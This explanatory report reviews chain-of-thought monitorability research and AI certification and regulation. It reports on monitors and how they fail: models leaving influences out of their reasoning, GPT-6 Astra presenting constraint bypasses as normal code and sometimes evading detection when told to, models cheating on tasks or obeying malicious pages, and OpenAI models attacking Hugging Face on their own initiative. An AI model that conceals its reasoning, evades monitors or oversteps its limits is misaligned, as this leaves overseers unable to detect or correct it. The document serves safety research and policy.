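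Such percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of hints, a language-model judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a method based partly on keyword matching gave 82.6%. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with its user. A reported faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the report also describes how faithfulness was judged.

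### Tasks that need written reasoning

Models can answer many of the questions in hint studies without written reasoning, so the text may be only a justification added afterwards. This is less likely on hard tasks, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers, only from earlier layers to later ones. To send a late layer's result through the stack again, the model has to write something down and read it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper for long multiplication.

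Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a *propensity* to reason in writing, which a model could lose. They add that even where writing is necessary, some relevant reasoning may not appear in the text.

Emmons, Jenner and others tested tasks of this kind in 2025, and monitors performed perfectly or almost perfectly, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). Emmons and the others argued that earlier failures occurred because the models didn't need their written reasoning.

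Bürger and colleagues then found failures on tasks where models did need it. In one, a model had to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and generated at least a thousand responses to estimate how often the model still got the diagnosis right. If the model is right with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

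R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if removing the fact lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%, R is 20%. The monitorability score is the share of correct responses whose text uses the fact as a reason, divided by R and capped at 1. If 2% of correct responses use the fact this way, the score is 0.1.

The reasoning counted as necessary only if a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a note about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason.

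The patient's sex and the note probably influenced the answer mostly through the written reasoning, by slightly shifting many steps that were about something else. The researchers tested whether the model had instead added the effect at the end. They took reasoning that the model had produced without one of these facts, up to the point where it had settled on an answer, then inserted the fact into the prompt and asked for the answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the note.

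Both sets of results can be right. Bürger and colleagues think the earlier tasks required many consecutive steps of reasoning about what the monitor was looking for, and they expect such reasoning to be visible. If so, a monitor is more likely to notice an agent that works out a complicated fraud than one that slightly favours some job applicants. They tested only harmless behaviour in models of up to 31 billion parameters, so this remains a hypothesis for larger models and dangerous behaviour. Their score also has a loophole, because a model that cites every fact as a reason gets full marks.

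### Measurements on current models

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate reasoning on *legibility* (whether a person can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models of the time did well on both. But a model can give a clear and complete argument for a diagnosis without mentioning that the patient's sex influenced it, so good ratings don't rule out the failures that Bürger and colleagues found.

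OpenAI uses a more direct test, which Guan and others developed in 2025. The agent carries out a task, and a second model answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a hint influenced the agent, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The second model sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. The score combines two rates:

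score = (share of positive cases the monitor flags) × (share of negative cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only the actions. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the difference arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter, and sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer.

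Some differences remained even between texts of the same length. In a test with health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning read like an independent argument. Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the reasoning isn't always more revealing than the answer. On coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a constraint, Astra tended to describe its workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more often stated that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't treat Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

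Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Only six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model with this control doesn't necessarily use it to mislead, and Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. But when testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

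Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of the tasks it can do without such reasoning, measured by how long they take a human, may have grown about tenfold. The argument that a model must reason in writing to do hard tasks therefore now applies to fewer tasks.

Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than the company's past models, though its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic found slightly more control over the reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. The companies use different tests, so these findings don't show whose model is easiest to monitor.

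### Why researchers want to keep reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ask developers to consider how their choices affect whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. They point out that when a model cheats on a task or obeys a malicious web page, its reasoning often shows this explicitly. The reasoning can also reveal that a safety test is faulty, or that the model has detected that it is being tested. They consider monitoring worthwhile even though it misses some misbehaviour, as long as developers also use other safeguards.

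Written reasoning can also help investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford called the models' reasoning one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

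### Training pressure on the text

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. If they also penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may stop writing it but still behave the same way. Korbak and colleagues warn that training answers to look good may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, and concluded that this probably had little effect on monitorability. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, states that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern.

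Some training pressure on the written reasoning may even make it more transparent. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* argues that this can happen when the text that earns a high score also helps the model reach the right output. For example, a model that has to track a series of coin flips benefits from writing down each result. The paper's predictions matched the measured monitorability on this task and on a coding task.

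*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model isn't trained to evade one. Monitorability improved in all three experimental models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method's effect on a system like Astra is unknown.

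### Reasoning in internal vectors

A model can also reason in vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, without turning the intermediate results into words. *Recurrent depth*, also called looping, allows more of this by sending the vectors through some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. The model can then take more steps between tokens, and a monitor can't read those steps.

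News reports in September 2026 said that Astra uses recurrent depth in part of its design, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the reports by saying that the company cares deeply about monitoring, and its researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

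Readable reasoning may become less informative even without looping. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence that better text prediction lets models do more without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish how strong this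 link is in their own models.

### What a certificate can claim from reasoning text

Tests of a monitor can support a claim about its detection rate. Suppose testers stage 300 varied runs in which an agent decides to make an unapproved payment, and the monitor flags all of them from the agent's reasoning. By the rule of three, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such runs. The developer must also specify the agent, the monitor, what the monitor has access to, the false-alarm rate, how long the agent reasoned and whether it was trying to avoid detection. If the developer lowers the reasoning effort and the agent's reasoning becomes shorter, the 1% figure no longer applies.

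Outsiders can't repeat such a test without the original reasoning, which many companies hide. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified evaluators access to it, along with relevant details of the model's architecture. They also want developers to report how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning improves detection. When they audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no company had reported all of these items, but each item had been reported by at least one company.

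A high detection rate doesn't prove that an unflagged decision is safe. Korbak and colleagues caution that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning internally. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. Harmless-looking text is better evidence that an agent didn't carry out a forbidden task if the agent can't do that task with its reasoning switched off. Even then, the thyroid experiment shows that reasoning the agent needs can leave out something that influenced the result.

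## What do regulators and certification standards accept?

Aviation authorities can approve a planner that computes its actions in flight if its developer can state exactly what it must do and prove that it finishes in time. A small optimiser can meet those conditions, but a reasoning model can't. The first aviation standard for machine learning won't change that soon, because its draft excludes systems that learn by trial and error. Makers of general-purpose AI have looser obligations. EU law requires makers of the largest models to evaluate them, and under a voluntary code those evaluations should take inference compute into account.

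An aircraft maker must obey the law but can choose how to show that it does. Authorities usually recognise an industry standard as one acceptable method, and a maker that prefers a different method has to persuade them that its evidence is as good. Research proposals don't have this recognition, although some of the most relevant ideas about run-time decisions exist only as proposals.

### Certifying a system while it runs

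Traditional certification requires the finished software and all its evidence before anyone uses the software. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, points out that engineers often settle a system's configuration only when they install or run it, and that adaptive systems create new functions in operation. Rushby therefore proposes doing part of the certification at those later stages. It would be based on an *assurance case*, an explicit argument that uses evidence to show that a goal is met, rather than on compliance with a standard.

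Each premise of the argument can then be checked when the evidence for it becomes available. For the car that needed 35 metres to stop from 20 m/s, engineers can prove before release that this distance is enough if the brakes deliver 8 m/s², but they can't prove that the brakes will do so on a particular icy morning. A sensor that estimates grip could check that premise during the drive, and the car would slow down whenever the premise failed.

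A later proposal, *dynamic certification*, applies similar thinking to the approval itself. An authority would approve specific uses in specific settings and revise the list as evidence arrives, much as the US Food and Drug Administration first approves some medicines for limited use. Developers would begin with models and laboratory tests, then try the system in real settings under close supervision, looking for conditions in which it fails, and finally monitor it in ordinary use. They could return to an earlier stage at any point and change the design as well as the permitted uses.

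The proposal's example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot. Engineers model the drone as a Markov decision process, leaving the chance of losing the connection as an unknown. Suppose a delivery crosses 50 street blocks, the connection fails on 1% of them, and one forced landing in 1,000 hits a robot. About one delivery in 2,000 then ends in a collision. In another district, where the connection fails on 4% of blocks, about one in 500 does. An authority that tolerates one in 1,000 could approve the first district and refuse the second.

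The result is only as accurate as those probabilities. By the rule of three, a supervised trial of 3,000 deliveries without a collision supports a collision rate below one in 1,000. That would meet the authority's limit but couldn't confirm the model's estimate of one in 2,000.

### What aviation standards ask of software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. Its objectives become more demanding as the potential harm from a software failure increases, from level E, where failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the standard assumes engineers specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it to the code and verify it with deterministic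 tests. Developers also have to examine the software's worst-case execution time.

None of this rules out an optimiser that runs in flight. An engineer could write the requirement as "by the deadline, return a permitted plan whose cost is within ε of the best, or report that no plan exists". Developers can trace the code to that requirement without listing the action for every state. The exact timing analyses and code proofs for small MPC solvers are the right kind of evidence, and the DO-333 supplement explains how formal proofs can replace some tests. The developer would still have to deal with rounding errors, interruptions by other programs and differences between the model and the aircraft.

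Neural networks fit certification standards much less well. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Developers also normally have to show that their tests exercise every part of the code, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single input can exercise all of a network's code. A developer could therefore reach 100% coverage with one test and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

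ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard first published in 2017, applies runtime assurance, so the developer concentrates the demanding verification on the monitor and its backup instead of the complex function, which could be a tree search or a neural network. An authority still has to accept this approach for the particular aircraft, and the developer has to show that recovery is always possible.

### The draft standard for machine learning

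Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to deal with machine learning. According to a presentation of its draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Training must finish before the model enters service, and the model can't change afterwards. The draft covers only functions that a safety assessment assigns to level C or lower.

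The committee left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to a second issue of the standard. It aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the document as a draft in late October, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The ban on changes in service applies to learning, so a reasoning model with fixed weights can produce a different plan for every situation and still count as non-adaptive. The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" systems, whose training has ended, and "learning" ones. Current reasoning models fall outside the first issue because their training includes reinforcement learning. A network trained on examples to imitate an MPC controller would be within its scope if the function were no more critical than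 level C.

### How the FAA and EASA are proceeding

The FAA has started with individual projects. In the best documented one, the avionics company Collins Aerospace wanted to use a compact neural network instead of a computationally intensive algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed to a method for using this evidence to show compliance with existing rules.

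The precedent is narrow because the function has the low assurance level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. It also concerns a network that replaces a heavy computation rather than one that deliberates in flight. Cofer, who reports the case with two coauthors, works for Collins. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA worries about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process. The FAA would rather see measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much a small change in the input alters its output.

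EASA has started with general rules. Its summary for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 AI assists people, level 2 AI can decide or act under their oversight, and level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. An applicant should be able to describe the system's intended function and limits, supply evidence for normal and abnormal conditions, and explain how it will detect worsening performance after release.

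In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, to adapt the general specifications to individual areas of aviation, was also still to come.

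In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that goes further than these proposed rules by adding reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and level 3 automation. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent summary of the opening chapters, the paper also covers language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. In the paper, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, and asks developers to define the conditions of use and contain the remaining uncertainty. The paper is non-binding guidance on possible future rules.

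The table applies these scopes to four kinds of planner:

| Planner | As ordinary software under DO-178C | First issue of the machine-learning standard | Behind a verified monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with a fixed linear model | possible if the solver's answers and timing can be verified | not needed | possible |
| Tree search with a hand-written evaluation | possible in principle, but hard to show that the chosen move meets the requirement | not needed | possible |
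| Tree search with a network trained by self-play | no practical route | outside its scope | possible |
| Reasoning language model | no practical route | outside its scope | possible only for precise rules with a safe fallback |

An optimiser that uses a new linear approximation at every step falls between the first two rows, because the developer also has to show that the approximation is accurate enough.

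### Two planners in space

NASA approves its own missions, so it could use onboard planners without waiting for a standard. In May 1999 the Remote Agent program controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days. It planned activities from a list of goals, carried them out and diagnosed faults. NASA ran the experiment while the probe was cruising between destinations and kept its ordinary fault protection active. Controllers on Earth could switch Remote Agent off.

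Two years earlier, researchers had applied a model checker to part of the software that carries out plans and found five previously unknown errors. The full program then went through extensive testing on the ground. On the second day of the experiment, however, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine when its plan required it. One process had checked for an event that hadn't happened yet, and the event occurred before the process started waiting for it. The process missed the signal, and the program's processes ended up waiting for each other.

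Controllers suspended Remote Agent and took over the engine. Later that week, the agent ran a shorter scenario and met the remaining objectives. The model checker had found an error of the same type in 1997, but in a different module. Ground tests had missed the error that occurred in flight because it required unlucky timing. The fault was in the code that carried out the plan, so proving that the planner finds good plans would not have prevented it.

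The onboard planner of the Perseverance Mars rover has a much narrower task. Operators on Earth choose the activities and give each one a priority, time limits and conditions, such as a minimum battery charge. The rover then adjusts the schedule as it carries out the activities. If a drive planned for two hours takes only 80 minutes, the rover can start its next observation earlier or sleep longer to save energy.

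The planner's designers also restricted its search. It takes activities in order of priority, gives each one a valid time and never moves it afterwards. For 20 activities, it makes 20 placements instead of searching through about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. It may miss a better schedule, but its running time is easier to predict on the rover's slow processor. Before sending a set of activities, operators can simulate it many times with different durations and change the priorities if an important activity is repeatedly left out.

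Remote Agent relied on a separate safety system and a short, supervised trial. Perseverance's planner is simple enough for routine use because people on Earth make most of the choices that would need a deeper search.

### Why training compute is a weak test for these systems

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which general-purpose models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic calculations. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's AI safety law uses the same threshold, along with the company's revenue.

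Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that a model below a training-compute threshold may become as capable as one above it if it gets enough inference compute. He cites research in which increasing inference compute tenfold improved performance as much as increasing training compute three- to tenfold. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute.

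At the cited exchange rate, a factor of 10,000, or four tenfold increases, would be worth between 3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000 times as much training. The model would perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. Even the low end is above the EU threshold, though it's below the Californian one.

The example also assumes that the gains continue for four tenfold increases, but Ord acknowledges that they often level off sooner. Still, a user with a few important tasks could afford very large amounts of inference on those alone. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the real case of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

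Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models with more training can also use extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models generally made better use of large budgets, which fits this, although newer models aren't always trained with more compute. Regulators can also use a threshold to pick out a handful of models without having to test the rest. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, also regards thresholds as a useful first screen that can't regulate what happens after training.

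Regulators could address this by setting a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning. Ord warns that this would make a clear rule less clear. Regulators could instead test models for dangerous capabilities with a large inference budget. The EU can already designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but California's law doesn't allow this.

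Inference does count towards the threshold when a company uses it in training, for example by letting a model reason at length and then training a new model to give the same answers quickly. But Ord notes that the threshold brings oversight only once the company places the model on the EU market, so outsiders might not know how capable its unreleased models are. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo finds that the Act does apply to AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions.

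### What AI developers have to test

The EU AI Act's threshold for who has duties doesn't mention inference. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models using methods that reflect the state of the art, including tests against attacks. This duty is binding, but the Act doesn't specify a number of tokens or attempts.

Companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Ord reports that the code requires developers to account for inference compute. Its safety chapter calls for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, for instance by adjusting inference compute and scaffolding, and that match how people are expected to use the model. Companies also have to update their risk report if the model's abilities change enough to undermine it. The code lists access to more tools and increased inference compute as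 possible causes of such a change.

A company that signs the code therefore can't rely on testing the model without reasoning if it sells the model with long reasoning. But the code sets no fixed budget, and not every change of scaffold requires a new evaluation, so someone has to judge whether a change is material. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how hard that can be, since changing only the harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score.

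Some companies have similar rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for capability tests with the strongest system settings and the best available scaffolds. It also covers changes in deployment that make an earlier report no longer applicable. Such a framework can be stricter than the law, but the company can change it.

Caparelli Piochi proposes adding more specific duties to the EU code as technical annexes. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can select for one call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also keep the full reasoning for auditors. Developers of models that anyone can download don't control the budget, so they would have to disclose it in the model's documentation instead.

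A token limit per call is not enough for an agent. If each call can use 50,000 tokens and a task takes 400 calls, the agent may use 20 million tokens. A useful declaration would also have to cover the total tokens for a task, the number of attempts and the scaffold.

Somebody would then have to check that the deployed agent keeps to its declared limits. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. Those 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 would be adequate if a state with advanced capabilities ran the model and wanted to deceive inspectors. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, since a second person rated only seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

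*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes putting the checks inside the organisations that use agents. Each rule would depend on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it is about to do and what other agents in the organisation have done. At a bank, for example, one agent might read confidential details of a deal and then delegate work to another that trades shares. Each agent could stay within its own permissions while together they broke the rule that keeps the two departments apart. The paper relates its framework to the EU AI Act, but the framework is a conceptual proposal without experimental results.
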